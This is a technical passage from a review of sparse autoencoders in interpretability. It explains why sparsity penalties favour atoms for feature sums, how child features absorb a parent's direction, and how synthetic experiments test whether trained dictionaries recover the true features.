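The same encoder fails if the features fire together at half strength, because all three latents are then zero. No other choice of weights would help, because a ReLU latent is active only on one side of a flat boundary. If it is off at $v_1$ and at $v_2$, it is also off at their midpoint, $\tfrac12 v_1 + \tfrac12 v_2$. A latent can fire on the sum and on neither feature alone only if the two strengths add up to more than 1, which is the condition for the sum to be a corner of the hull. More generally, in a finite dataset, a ReLU latent can respond to one activation and no other only if that activation is an extreme point.

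A sparse autoencoder's sparsity penalty favors giving a sum its own latent, but a one-pass encoder's ability to do this depends on whether the sum is a corner of the hull. If the sum lies inside the hull, its latent must also respond to some activations of the single features, so it lowers the penalty by less.

### When pairs need more latents

The argument for sums is strongest in the colour-and-shape example, where the separate features never fire alone. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research, uses a version with two colours and two shapes. A dictionary needs four atoms to represent either the separate features or their combinations, but each input activates two atoms in the first case and only one in the second. The researchers conclude that an SAE will learn the combinations even if later layers of the network use colour and shape separately,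 and they doubt that changing the sparsity penalty would help.

They also gave a counterexample in reply to a comment, to clarify that they don't expect SAEs to learn only combinations. The example has two groups of nine features, with three active in each group. A dictionary with a latent for each of the 18 features has six active latents, while a dictionary with a latent for each of the 81 cross-group pairs has nine, because each of the three active features in one group pairs with each of the three in the other. With $k$ active features per group, the counts are $2k$ and $k^2$, so the dictionary of pairs is sparser for $k = 1$, equally sparse for $k = 2$ and less sparse for $k \geq 3$.

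The count of nine assumes that a pair's latent fires whenever both its features are active. That is a natural assumption for a one-pass encoder, but the best code can use fewer latents. If all six features have strength 1, three pairs that use each feature once reconstruct the activation exactly. The example also depends on counting active latents. If the feature directions are perpendicular, the L1 norm is 6 for the separate features and $3\sqrt2 \approx 4.24$ for the pairs, whether three pairs or all nine are active. Under an L1 penalty, the 81 pairs would therefore still have the lower loss if the dictionary were large enough to include them.

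The number of atoms favours the separate features more reliably, since they need 18 atoms instead of 81. They can also reconstruct activations in which one group fires more strongly than the other, which sums of pairs cannot do exactly. So whether an SAE learns sums depends on how many features of each group are active, on the penalty and on the width of the dictionary. The researchers add that even a sparser dictionary of separate features is not necessarily the one the network uses.

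### Which dictionaries can be optimal?

We can't tell what the best dictionary looks like by comparing a few hand-picked ones. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives a condition that every optimal dictionary must meet, without assuming anything about how the data were generated. The condition applies to the L1 loss with the best possible code and a freely chosen bias.

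The case of two latents shows where the condition comes from. As with the ambiguous parent and child of Gillis and Rajkó, the reconstruction stays the same if $z_1$ becomes $z_1 - \epsilon z_2$ and $w_2$ becomes $w_2 + \epsilon w_1$. At an optimum, no such change with a small $\epsilon$ can lower the penalty. For positive $\epsilon$, the first latent would become negative on inputs where it is off and the second is on. To prevent this, we have to raise the first latent on every input and adjust the bias to compensate. Raising it adds more to the penalty than the change removes, as long as the second latent is sometimes strong while the first is off. For negative $\epsilon$, the change adds some of $z_2$ to $z_1$, which does not lower the penalty if both latents are sometimes off together.

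For the whole dictionary, divide each latent by its average over the data and subtract 1. The resulting normalised code $y_j$ is −1 when latent $j$ is off and averages zero. If $\theta_{dj}$ is the angle between atoms $d$ and $j$, the condition for each latent $d$ is

$$(-\cos\theta_{d1}, -\cos\theta_{d2}, \dots) \in \operatorname{conv}\{\, y^{(i)} : z_d^{(i)} = 0 \,\}.$$

The negatives of the cosines must lie in the convex hull of the normalised codes that occur while latent $d$ is off.

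For two latents, the hull is an interval. Suppose ears fire at strength 1 on 10% of inputs, so their average is 0.1. On inputs without fur, the normalised code for ears is −1 when they are absent and $1/0.1 - 1 = 9$ when they are present. The interval from −1 to 9 always contains $-\cos\theta$, so the two latents pass whatever the angle $\theta$ between their atoms.

The interval doesn't depend on how often ears appear without fur, so strongly correlated features can be stable. For example, if two features fire together on 9.99% of inputs and each fires alone on 0.01%, their correlation is 0.999, but they still satisfy the condition at every angle. Two kinds of pair can fail it. If the features are never off together, the interval loses its lower end, and atoms that point in similar directions become unstable. If one feature never fires without the other, as with a child feature and its parent,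 the interval shrinks to the single point −1, and the pair fails unless the atoms coincide. Dorrell trained two-atom dictionaries at various angles on data with independent features, features that are never off together, and correlated features. The latents mixed the features noticeably only where the condition predicted it.

Stability here means that each latent keeps responding to one feature. The correlated features are stable in principle, but their atoms match the true directions exactly only as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Dorrell notes that correlated features mix slightly at larger values. A small calculation with two perpendicular features, two atoms, all strengths equal to 1 and an ordinary penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ shows that the mixing can be large. The calculation considers only dictionaries that treat the features symmetrically. If the features fire together as often as each fires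 alone, the best atoms tilt 2.5° towards each other. If they fire together ten times as often, the tilt is about 15°. For the pair with a correlation of 0.999 it is 44°, so both atoms nearly coincide with the sum. To bring that tilt below 3°, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.0001.

The condition also fails to exclude Till's dictionary. If the latents for $v_1$, $v_2$ and their sum never fire together and each fires on 5% of inputs, they pass easily. Dorrell stresses that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, so passing it does not show that the atoms are single features. An SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model, passed the pairwise version for all 14 million pairs tested, but a single token on which the second feature fires without the first can be enough for a pair to pass.

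The condition does give a definite result for groups in which one member is always present. Suppose every input is red, blue or green, with each colour equally common, so the three are never all off together. The condition then rules out perpendicular atoms for the colours but allows three atoms at 120° to each other, which are the centred colour vectors of Trager and colleagues.

### Very wide dictionaries

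If two atoms with different directions are active on one activation, a single atom that points straight at the activation reconstructs it equally well with a lower L1 penalty, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. Building on earlier work by Bach and colleagues, Dorrell shows that the optimal solution for a very wide dictionary is therefore to give each ray of data its own atom. A ray is a half-line from the bias, and all the activations on it share an atom.

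The optimal bias is close to the geometric median when $\lambda$ is small. This is the point with the smallest total distance to the data, and it is zero if more than half of the activations are zero. Activations within $\lambda/2$ of the bias need no atom at all. (Dorrell writes the penalty as $2\lambda$, so this distance is $\lambda$ in the paper.)

Whether a new atom would help depends on the length of the reconstruction error. If a locally optimal dictionary leaves no error longer than $\lambda/2$, it is also globally optimal. In the pair example with $\lambda = 0.1$, separate atoms shrink each coefficient by 0.05, which leaves an error of length 0.071 on $v_1 + v_2$. This exceeds $\lambda/2 = 0.05$, so another atom lowers the loss. With the joint atom, the error is exactly 0.05.

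If fur and ears each have strength 1 whenever they fire, the data lie on three rays, and the wide dictionary has one atom for fur, one for ears and one for their sum. If strengths vary continuously, nearly every activation lies on its own ray. The number of atoms then depends on how many directions the dataset contains, whether or not they are at the edge of the data cone.

Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points in a two-dimensional cross, and only four latents became active, one per arm. For data that vary along a single line, the optimum uses one or two atoms. If the variable is at its minimum more than half the time, the bias is at that end of the line and one atom is enough. Otherwise, the bias is in the middle and the optimum uses two opposite atoms.

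An SAE's encoder may prevent it from reaching this limit. Replying to a comment about unlimited width, Till doubted that a single hidden layer could stop latents from firing on nearby directions unless all activations had the same length. The half-space argument above supports this, since activations of equal length are all extreme points. Experiments by Michaud and colleagues fit the same pattern. SAEs kept lowering their loss on points from a circle by covering it with more latents, but when the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the improvement stopped at about two latents per dimension. The one-atom-per-ray dictionary therefore describes normalised activations better than raw ones.

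### Range rather than independence

The emphasis on which combinations occur, instead of how often, comes from earlier work on neurons. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) asked when each neuron in an efficient network responds to one source variable and when neurons mix several. Their network is a linear autoencoder with nonnegative neuron activity. It must reconstruct the sources perfectly while minimizing the squared activities and squared weights.

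Neurons mix sources because of the bias that keeps their activity nonnegative. Suppose two uncorrelated sources each range from −1 to 1. Two separate neurons with unit weights need a bias of 1 each, which contributes $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ to the average squared activity. A neuron that responds to the sum of the sources needs a bias of 2 if both can be −1 at once, and this contributes 4. If the data has no points near (−1, −1) and the sum never falls below −1, a bias of 1 is enough and contributes only 1, which is less than the 2 from separate neurons. The bias contributions are equal when the lowest sum is $-\sqrt2$.

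The optimal neurons separate the sources exactly when the convex hull of the source values encloses an ellipse, as in the later theorem in *Convex Efficient Coding*. Here the ellipse depends only on the sources' minima and correlations. Dorrell and colleagues illustrated this with two datasets that differed by a single point. In the dataset that included the point, the hull enclosed the ellipse and every neuron responded to one source. Removing the point caused some neurons to mix the two sources.

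The researchers then tested nonlinear networks, removing larger corners of the data. In one task, an image contained a single bright pixel, and the network had to report two numbers from 1 to 9, one for the region the pixel was in and one for its position within that region. As the researchers removed combinations from the corners of the 9-by-9 grid of possible answers, neurons increasingly mixed the two variables. Removing the diagonal did not cause mixing. Correlating the variables while keeping the full range of combinations caused less mixing than removing corners, even when both changes made the variables equally dependent statistically. The results were similar for a nonlinear autoencoder and for a network trained on images of three-dimensional scenes.

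These corners play a different role from the corners that mislead a vertex finder. A sufficient condition in the paper is that each source reaches its minimum both when the other is at its minimum and when the other is at its maximum. For fur and ears, this requires inputs with neither feature and inputs with each feature alone at full strength, but not the corner (1, 1), where both are at full strength. The 2026 condition for dictionaries likewise depends on how far one latent ranges while another is off.

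The theorem does not answer Till's argument, however, because its setting excludes two things the argument depends on. Each neuron's activity is a linear function of the sources plus a constant, so no neuron can respond to fur and ears together while ignoring each one alone. Reconstruction must also be perfect, so the network cannot drop a rare feature to reduce the penalty on a common pair. This requirement also allows a single rare point to change the result. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the optimal network ignored very improbable points. *Convex Efficient Coding* extends the theorem to sources with overlapping directions and finds that overlap can cause mixing or prevent it, but it keeps the same kind of neuron. A full range of combinations can therefore keep fur and ears in separate neurons in this setting, while a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data could still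 use a spare latent for their sum.

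## How do child features swallow their parent's direction?

Fur and ears still need an atom each, so an atom for the two together has to be an extra one. An extra atom isn't needed when one feature never fires without the other. Every labrador is a dog, so an input that activates a "labrador" feature should also activate a "dog" feature, while a poodle activates "dog" without "labrador". "Dog" is the parent and "labrador" is the child. An atom for their sum can replace the child's atom, so the dictionary doesn't have to grow or drop another feature.

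### One parent and one child

Let $p$ and $c$ be the directions of the parent and the child, perpendicular and of unit length, and let both fire at strength 1. The activations are then 0, $p$ and $p + c$. As before, the data cone is a 45° wedge with edges $p$ and $p + c$, and $c$ lies outside it. Two dictionaries of two atoms each can reconstruct these activations exactly:

| Atoms | L1 norm on $p$ | L1 norm on $p + c$ | Active latents on $p + c$ |
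|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $c$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $p$ and $(p + c)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

The second dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty and is no worse in any other respect. Without a bias, no dictionary of any width can do better on these data, because the L1 norm of an exact code can't be smaller than the length of the activation, and the second dictionary reaches that minimum on both $p$ and $p + c$.

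*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect "feature absorption". The child's latent adds the parent's direction as well as its own, and the parent's latent doesn't fire when the child does. The paper's main example is a latent that seems to detect words starting with S but doesn't fire on "short", because a latent for "short" already adds the "starts with S" direction.

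A one-pass encoder can produce this code easily. If $x_p$ and $x_c$ are the coordinates of the activation along $p$ and $c$, the two latents are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_p - x_c) \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_c).$$

The encoder for fur and ears needed a threshold, so it failed when both features fired at half strength. This encoder has no threshold and works at any strength, as long as the parent and child fire equally strongly. Longer chains, such as "animal", "dog" and "labrador", save more.

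### What a trained autoencoder does

Chanin and colleagues tested this with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 fired on 25% of inputs and features 1, 2 and 3 each fired on 5%, all at strength 1. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million such activations, using an L1 penalty with a coefficient of only 0.00003.

When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four, and both the encoder and the decoder matched the true directions. The researchers then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 fired, while keeping its overall rate at 5%. The SAE now learned the following:

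| Latent | When it fires | Its atom |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Feature 0 without feature 1 | Feature 0 |
| Child | Feature 1 | Feature 0 + feature 1 |
| The other two | Feature 2; feature 3 | Feature 2; feature 3 |

The atoms for the parent and the child are the two edges of the data cone, so the child's atom is a spurious extreme ray. The parent's atom is correct, but its latent misses a fifth of the inputs on which the parent fires. Someone who checked only the atom's direction, or only the inputs that activate the latent most strongly, would not notice the missed inputs.

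### The proof

To show why training moves towards absorption, Chanin and colleagues consider a family of autoencoders with a parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The parent has encoder direction $p - \delta c$ and atom $p$, and the child has encoder direction $c$ and atom $c + \delta p$. Absorption is absent at $\delta = 0$ and complete at $\delta = 1$.

On an input with only the parent, the latents are 1 and 0 and the reconstruction is $p$. On an input with both, they are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

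$$(1 - \delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c.$$

The reconstruction is therefore exact for every $\delta$. If both features fire on a fraction $q_{pc}$ of inputs and the parent fires alone on a fraction $q_p$, the average L1 norm is

$$q_{pc}\,(2 - \delta) + q_p.$$

The loss falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so gradient descent within this family leads to complete absorption. The algebra is the same as in Gillis and Rajkó's argument that a parent and child are ambiguous. The sparsity penalty resolves this ambiguity in favour of the mixed description.

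The proof does not fix the length of the atoms, and the child's atom grows from length 1 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, which exaggerates the reduction in the L1 norm. With unit-length atoms, the L1 norm on $p + c$ is $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$. This also decreases steadily, from 2 to 1.41, so the conclusion holds, but the reduction per joint firing is 0.59 instead of 1.

L0, the number of active latents, behaves differently because both latents stay active until $\delta$ reaches 1. An L0 penalty therefore drops only when absorption is complete. Even so, Chanin and colleagues report that absorption also affects TopK SAEs, which limit L0 directly.

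### Varying strengths and exceptions

Strict hierarchies with constant strengths are probably rare in a real network, so Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1. The result was what they call partial absorption. When both features fired at strength 1, the child's latent activated at 1.27 and the parent's at 0.22. The parent's latent fell to 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.9, and to zero when it was 0.75.

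These numbers imply that the child's atom pointed along $c + 0.78p$. The atom supplied 0.78 units of the parent for each unit of the child, and the parent's latent added the rest. The atom could not include much more of the parent, because latents are nonnegative and nothing could subtract the excess on inputs where the parent was weak. The amount absorbed therefore depends on how weak the parent can be while the child is strong, which also determines the edge of the data cone. If the parent is sometimes near zero while the child fires strongly, that edge is close to $c$ and the child's atom absorbs little of the parent.

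In another test, the child fired without its parent 5% of the time. When both fired, the parent's latent was 0.67 instead of 1. The child's atom pointed along roughly $c + 0.33p$, about 18° from the child's true direction, $c$, so the reconstruction wrongly included some of the parent when the child fired alone.

These exceptions make the size of the penalty matter. In a strict hierarchy, any positive $\lambda$ favours complete absorption, which is why a coefficient of 0.00003 was enough. If the child fires alone 5% of the time, tilting its atom towards the parent adds error on those inputs. Under the loss from the first section, with all strengths equal to 1 and the parent's atom fixed, the best tilt is about 5° at $\lambda = 0.01$. By $\lambda = 0.1$ it is almost 45°, and the parent's latent no longer fires alongside the child's.

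### A parent that never fires alone

Some parent features always fire with one of their children. Every dog belongs to some breed or mixture of breeds, so a network might never represent "dog" alone. Suppose there are $k$ children with directions $c_1, \dots, c_k$, perpendicular to each other and to $p$, and each input with the parent has exactly one of them. The activations are $p + c_1, \dots, p + c_k$. Each is an extreme ray 45° from $p$.

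The parent's own direction lies outside the cone. Any nonnegative combination of the activations can be rescaled to $p + \sum_i w_i c_i$, where the weights $w_i$ are nonnegative and add up to one. The part that comes from the children is shortest when the weights are equal, and its length is then $1/\sqrt k$. The closest that the cone comes to $p$ is therefore a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/k}}.$$

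| Children | Highest cosine with $p$ | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.816 | 35° |
| 4 | 0.894 | 27° |
| 10 | 0.953 | 18° |
| 100 | 0.995 | 6° |

With 100 breeds, the cone almost contains the parent. But the direction closest to the parent is in the middle of the cone, and the edges are still 45° from the parent. Successive projection on these data would return $k$ breeds, each with the parent's direction mixed in, and never the parent itself.

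Sparse dictionaries also favour the breeds. Representing the $k$ sums takes $k$ atoms and one active latent per input, while representing the parent and children separately takes $k + 1$ atoms and two active latents. The sums need fewer of both, so the parent ends up without a latent. If the dictionary has only one atom for the whole family and the children are equally common, the atom with the smallest reconstruction error is the average direction, $p + \tfrac1k\sum_i c_i$. A narrow SAE can therefore have a general "dog" latent that a wide one replaces with breed latents, as in the feature splitting that Bricken and colleagues observed.

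It is also unclear which direction deserves the name "parent". Let $m$ be the average of the children's directions, and write each activation as

$$p + c_i = (p + m) + (c_i - m).$$

The new parent, $p + m$, is the average of the activations, and the children's offsets $c_i - m$ add up to zero. The data are unchanged, but this parent lies at the centre of the cone instead of outside it. It would not be an extreme ray even if it sometimes fired alone, because it is the average of the sums around it, just as rock lies halfway between rock with heads and rock with tails. If the parent never appears without a child, we cannot tell from the activations whether $p$ or $p + m$ is the right parent.

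A parent can also make the sum of two of its children an extreme ray of the cone. Without a parent, the sum of two features that each sometimes fire alone is a corner of the hull but not an extreme ray of the cone. If a parent is present at strength 1 whenever either child fires, the activations are $p$, $p + c_1$, $p + c_2$ and $p + c_1 + c_2$. These four points form a square on the slice where the parent's coordinate is 1, so each one spans an extreme ray. Switching from the hull to the cone then no longer removes the spurious corner.

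### Why the absorbed code is stable

A parent and child with separate atoms fail Dorrell's optimality condition because the child's latent is never active while the parent's is off. Absorption fixes this by stopping the two latents from firing together. At the rates used by Chanin and colleagues, the parent's latent then fires on 20% of inputs and the child's on another 5%. While the parent's latent is off, the normalised code of the child's latent runs from −1 to $1/0.05 - 1 = 19$. While the child's is off, the parent's runs from −1 to $1/0.2 - 1 = 4$. Both intervals contain −0.71, the negative of the cosine between the atoms, so the pair meets the condition. In Dorrell's account, absorption is a form of feature splitting in which one of the categories is "dog, but none of the breeds that have their own latent".

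Dorrell derives a similar result for a child that has no latent. If a dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", the optimal "dog" atom tilts towards the labrador direction, even if the two features are perpendicular. At the same rates and with a negligible penalty, the best single atom for the pair is 13° from the parent. The parent's atom is therefore also wrong, which does not happen in the four-feature experiment because the child has a latent there.

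Whether two features form a hierarchy also depends on the dataset. Dorrell took an SAE trained on GPT-2's activations for English web text, where no pair of latents had violated the condition, and ran it on French and German Wikipedia and on code. Some pairs then violated the condition, and these violations tended to be hierarchical. For example, a latent for French loanwords, which is sparse on English text, fired widely on French text, including every time a latent for words like "as" fired. Training an SAE on French text would therefore favor absorbing one latent into the other, but training on English text would not.

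### Could training get stuck there?

In these arguments, absorption is the best solution to the training problem. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it might also be a poor solution that training reaches and cannot easily leave. The loss in this paper contains only the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty. The paper studies partial minima, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone does not reduce the loss, as long as each latent keeps responding to the same features.

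In the paper's simplest example, two perpendicular features share one latent whose atom lies along the diagonal, and a second latent is dead. Each feature is reconstructed as $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce the error, although using two separate latents would reduce it to zero. A theorem in the paper extends this result to any division of the features among latents in which some latent responds to several features, provided that an encoder can produce that division.

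However, the proof appears to contain an error. Suppose the two features have weights $M_1$ and $M_2$ in the loss, and the shared latent responds to them at strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$. The best encoder requires $a_1$ and $a_2$ to be proportional to the atom's components $w_1$ and $w_2$, while the best decoder requires $M_1 a_1$ and $M_2 a_2$ to be proportional to those same components. Both conditions can hold only if $M_1 = M_2$, so there is no such partial minimum when one feature is more common or stronger than the other. The theorem therefore can't be true as generally as the paper states it.

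Tang and colleagues' second theorem concerns absorption. Suppose one latent responds to four dog breeds. They scale down its encoder direction until the breed with the weakest response, say the border collie, falls below the firing threshold, and then add a latent for that breed. This construction shows that an encoder can produce the absorption pattern, but not that training tends to produce it.

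The analysis also leaves out the main cause of absorption in the toy experiment, the joint firing of parent and child, because its approximate loss counts only inputs with one active feature. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume independent features and extreme sparsity. Their bound on the approximation error is weak unless each of $n$ features fires on far fewer than one in $n$ inputs. At one in $n$, the bound is as large as the greatest possible reconstruction error. Getting stuck may contribute to absorption in practice, but the case for the sparsity penalty as a cause is much stronger.

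### The opposite merger

Zhang and colleagues also use the word "absorption" in *HiPACE*, but for children that merge into a shared parent direction. Their parent is a unit vector $v$, and each child has the direction $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$. The unit vectors $r_i$ are perpendicular to $v$ and to each other, and $\alpha$ sets how much a child differs from its parent. If $k$ children are active, the activation is

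$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i \text{ active}} r_i.$$

They compare two dictionaries under a loss that adds $\lambda$ for each active latent to the squared reconstruction error. A dictionary with an atom for every child $u_i$ reconstructs $x$ exactly with $k$ latents and costs $\lambda k$. A dictionary with the single atom $v$ uses one latent but misses everything that distinguishes the children, so it costs $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

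$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this boundary is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of active children grows. With one active child, the child's atom always gives a lower loss.

The two meanings of "absorption" are nearly opposite. Each $u_i$ already contains the parent's direction, so the children have swallowed their parent in the dictionary that HiPACE counts as free of absorption. A stronger penalty favours both kinds of merger, but only Chanin and colleagues' kind keeps the information about which child is present. Zhang and colleagues distinguish these two meanings and a third, which concerns whether a child's latent fires on a particular input, and warn against comparing results across meanings.

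On synthetic data, the observed switch came within 6% of the formula's prediction in all 30 settings tested. But this test compared the same two strategies as the formula, so it mainly confirms the algebra and the averaging over different numbers of active children. Trained TopK SAEs, a harder test, switched at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a parent atom alongside atoms for the differences between children.

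The evidence from a language model is weaker. Zhang and colleagues took families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and ran them through public SAEs for Pythia-160m. They preregistered a prediction that families with a higher estimated boundary would share a single strongest latent less often, with a correlation of −0.6 or below. The correlation was instead +0.41. They traced this to family size, because small families are more likely to share a latent by chance.

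They then used the same 50 families to develop another measure, which compares how well the SAE's atoms match a family's parent direction with how well they match its children's directions. Its correlation with the estimated boundary, controlling for family size, was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. On new families, with the method fixed in advance, the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. Randomly assembled families did not show these correlations.

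This supports the idea that closely related words tend to share a parent-like atom. It is less convincing as a test of the formula, because the estimated boundary uses family size in place of the number of active children. Controlling for family size leaves mostly how much the children differ, and many theories would predict more sharing among similar words. An intervention also did not distinguish parent from child. Adding either the parent's direction or a child's direction to the activations at layer 6 raised the model's preference for words in the parent category by 0.052.

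### Do language models represent hierarchies this way?

The toy models assume that a child's activation is its parent's direction plus a perpendicular part. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) argues for a similar structure at the output of language models. A model scores each possible next token by the inner product between its final activation and a vector for that token. Park and colleagues look for a vector for "animal" that, when added to the activation, makes animal words more likely without changing the relative probability of mammal and bird words.

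For this to work, every animal word must have the same inner product with the "animal" vector. The difference between "mammal" and "bird" is then perpendicular to "animal". "Mammal" is "animal" plus a perpendicular offset, which is the sum $p + c$ from the toy model. A category with the members mammal, bird, reptile and fish becomes a polytope with one vertex for each member, and the parent, "animal", is not a vertex.

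Park and colleagues first whitened the token vectors in Gemma and LLaMA-3, changing coordinates so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. They then estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts and found that the geometry of these concept vectors matched WordNet's hierarchy.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that these results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. Any four points not in one plane are the vertices of a tetrahedron, so we learn little about meaning from finding one. An earlier version of the critique, *The geometry of feelings and nonsense*, found similar shapes for categories of unrelated words. A reader who repeated the test with random tokens also found simplices (the triangle, the tetrahedron and their higher-dimensional counterparts), but their vertices were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories.

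The perpendicular offsets can also arise by arithmetic. Whitening pushes token vectors towards being perpendicular. Suppose three unrelated tokens have perpendicular unit vectors $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$, and we call them a family with the average $m = \tfrac13(t_1 + t_2 + t_3)$ as its parent. Then

$$m \cdot (t_1 - m) = \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = 0,$$

so each "child" differs from its "parent" by a perpendicular offset, although the family is meaningless.

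The original researchers accepted that their first experiments lacked baselines and added some. When they paired children with random parents, the offsets were not perpendicular, so high dimension alone does not explain the result. When they shuffled the token vectors but kept each child's words inside its parent's list, the offsets were still perpendicular, as the calculation above predicts. When they then estimated parent and child from separate sets of words, the offsets stayed perpendicular for the real concepts but not for the shuffled ones.

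The last comparison is the most informative. If the parent is estimated from $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$, an unrelated fourth token gives $m \cdot (t_4 - m) = -\tfrac13$. To give zero, a word left out of the estimate must project onto the parent as strongly as the words included in it. Real animal words seem to do so, which is evidence for a shared "animal" direction. The tetrahedra do not provide such evidence. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the hierarchical geometry to word co-occurrence in text, much as Prieto and colleagues explain the circle of months.

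Park and colleagues' result concerns the output vectors of tokens, whereas SAEs usually work on activations in earlier layers. Whitening also changes angles, so directions that are perpendicular after whitening may not have been perpendicular before. But absorption does not require perpendicular directions, because an atom for their sum lowers the L1 penalty at any angle between 0° and 180°.

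## Do trained sparse autoencoders learn these sums?

The best possible dictionary often contains sums, and the SAE trained in the four-feature absorption experiment learned one. To see how general this is, researchers train SAEs on synthetic data, where every source feature is known, and compare the learned atoms with those features. The results range from clean sums to atoms with no clear match.

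### Two pairs of features in a plane

An early experiment from 2024 used the smallest version of the colour-and-shape example, with four features in two pairs. Every input activated exactly one feature from each pair. The experimenters trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues to compress the four features into two dimensions. The network put the members of each pair in opposite directions, with one pair along each axis. Two features with strengths $a$ and $b$ therefore produce one of the activations $(\pm a, \pm b)$. The experimenters then trained SAEs on these activations and checked whether the atoms pointed along the axes (the features) or the diagonals (the sums).

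In the first version, both features always fired at the same strength, so every activation lay on a diagonal. The SAEs mostly learned diagonal atoms. Of five SAEs with the same settings, only one had an atom along a true feature. Even so, few settings seem to have produced the dictionary with the lowest loss, which consists of four exact diagonals.

In the second version, the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, and nearly all the SAEs learned exact diagonals. This is more surprising, because the activations now filled a whole square. The L1 penalty explains it. If $a \ge b \ge 0$, then

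$$(a, b) = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\,u + \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\,w, \qquad u = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1), \quad w = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, -1).$$

The L1 norm is $\sqrt2\,a$ with diagonal atoms and $a + b$ with atoms along the axes. These average 0.94 and 1, so the diagonal atoms have a slightly lower penalty on average, even though the strengths are independent.

The corners of the square are the four sums, so these SAEs learned atoms that point at extreme points of the hull. Critics replied that such data do not identify the axes as the true features.

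The experimenters also let some inputs activate only one feature, which strengthens the case for treating the axes as the right answer. An activation along an axis has an L1 norm of $a$ with the true features and $\sqrt2\,a$ with the diagonals. If we compare only these two dictionaries and ignore shrinkage, the true features have the lower penalty once more than about 22% of inputs activate a single feature. When the experimenters raised this share to 50% and 75%, more of the SAEs found the true features, but some still learned diagonals at 75%, and no learning rate or penalty reliably prevented it. By this calculation, the remaining diagonals were failures of training, because the true features would have had a lower loss.

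### 256 features in 64 dimensions

Results in two dimensions are a poor guide to a layer with thousands. MAIS (Math for AI Safety), the research agenda that accompanies Levine's survey, includes a much larger test as open problem MAIS-O43. This problem is about the dictionaries that training produces, whereas the survey's own open problem is about the best dictionary. The task is to find how the probabilities of recovery, merging and splitting change with the amount of nesting, the penalty and the size of the dictionary. Plascencia, who ran the experiment in 2026, writes that the main competition was expected to be between recovery and merging, with splitting as a secondary effect.

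The data contain 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature fires on one input in 32, so about eight are active at a time, with strengths between 1 and 2. The features form 128 pairs. In a chosen share of these pairs, the second feature is a child that fires only when the first, its parent, fires.

A dictionary recovers the features if each one has its own atom with a cosine of at least 0.95. A feature is split if two or more atoms reach that cosine with it. As in the first section, an atom is a merge if it lies within 0.05 of a positive combination of two features and has a cosine of at most 0.9 with each. The 0.9 limit excludes atoms that are close to one feature with a little of the other mixed in.

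Plascencia trained 200 SAEs across ten combinations of settings and found no full recovery and no merge. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but most atoms pointed at neither a feature nor a sum of two features. Plascencia calls this the diffuse phase. The table shows the results for 256 latents when half the pairs are nested. A feature's best cosine is its cosine with the closest atom, and the table gives the median over features. Plascencia puts a factor of ½ before the reconstruction error, so each $\lambda$ here corresponds to $2\lambda$ in the loss from the first section.

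| $\lambda$ | Median best cosine | Features with a best cosine of at least 0.9 | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.47 | 2 | 80 |
| 0.0003 | 0.51 | 10 | 75 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 15 | 78 |
| 0.003 | 0.73 | 23 | 115 |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0 | 122 |

Only about six source features are active per input in these data, so the codes are far from sparse. A dictionary of 256 random atoms would have a typical best cosine of about 0.35, so training moved the atoms towards the features, but not far enough. In 44 of the 200 runs, at least one feature reached the 0.95 threshold and so got its own atom, with 215 matches in total out of a possible 51,200.

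Doubling the number of updates at the best penalty raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. The original training procedure computes every update from all 262,144 samples, so Plascencia also tried the standard method, which uses small random batches. It reached a similar plateau about 64 times faster. This made it practical to train 3,300 more SAEs covering all 165 combinations of settings, and again none recovered the dictionary or merged a pair. A third of these SAEs had only 128 latents and could not have recovered 256 features. With 512 latents, the best combination of settings gave 4.6% of the features their own atom.

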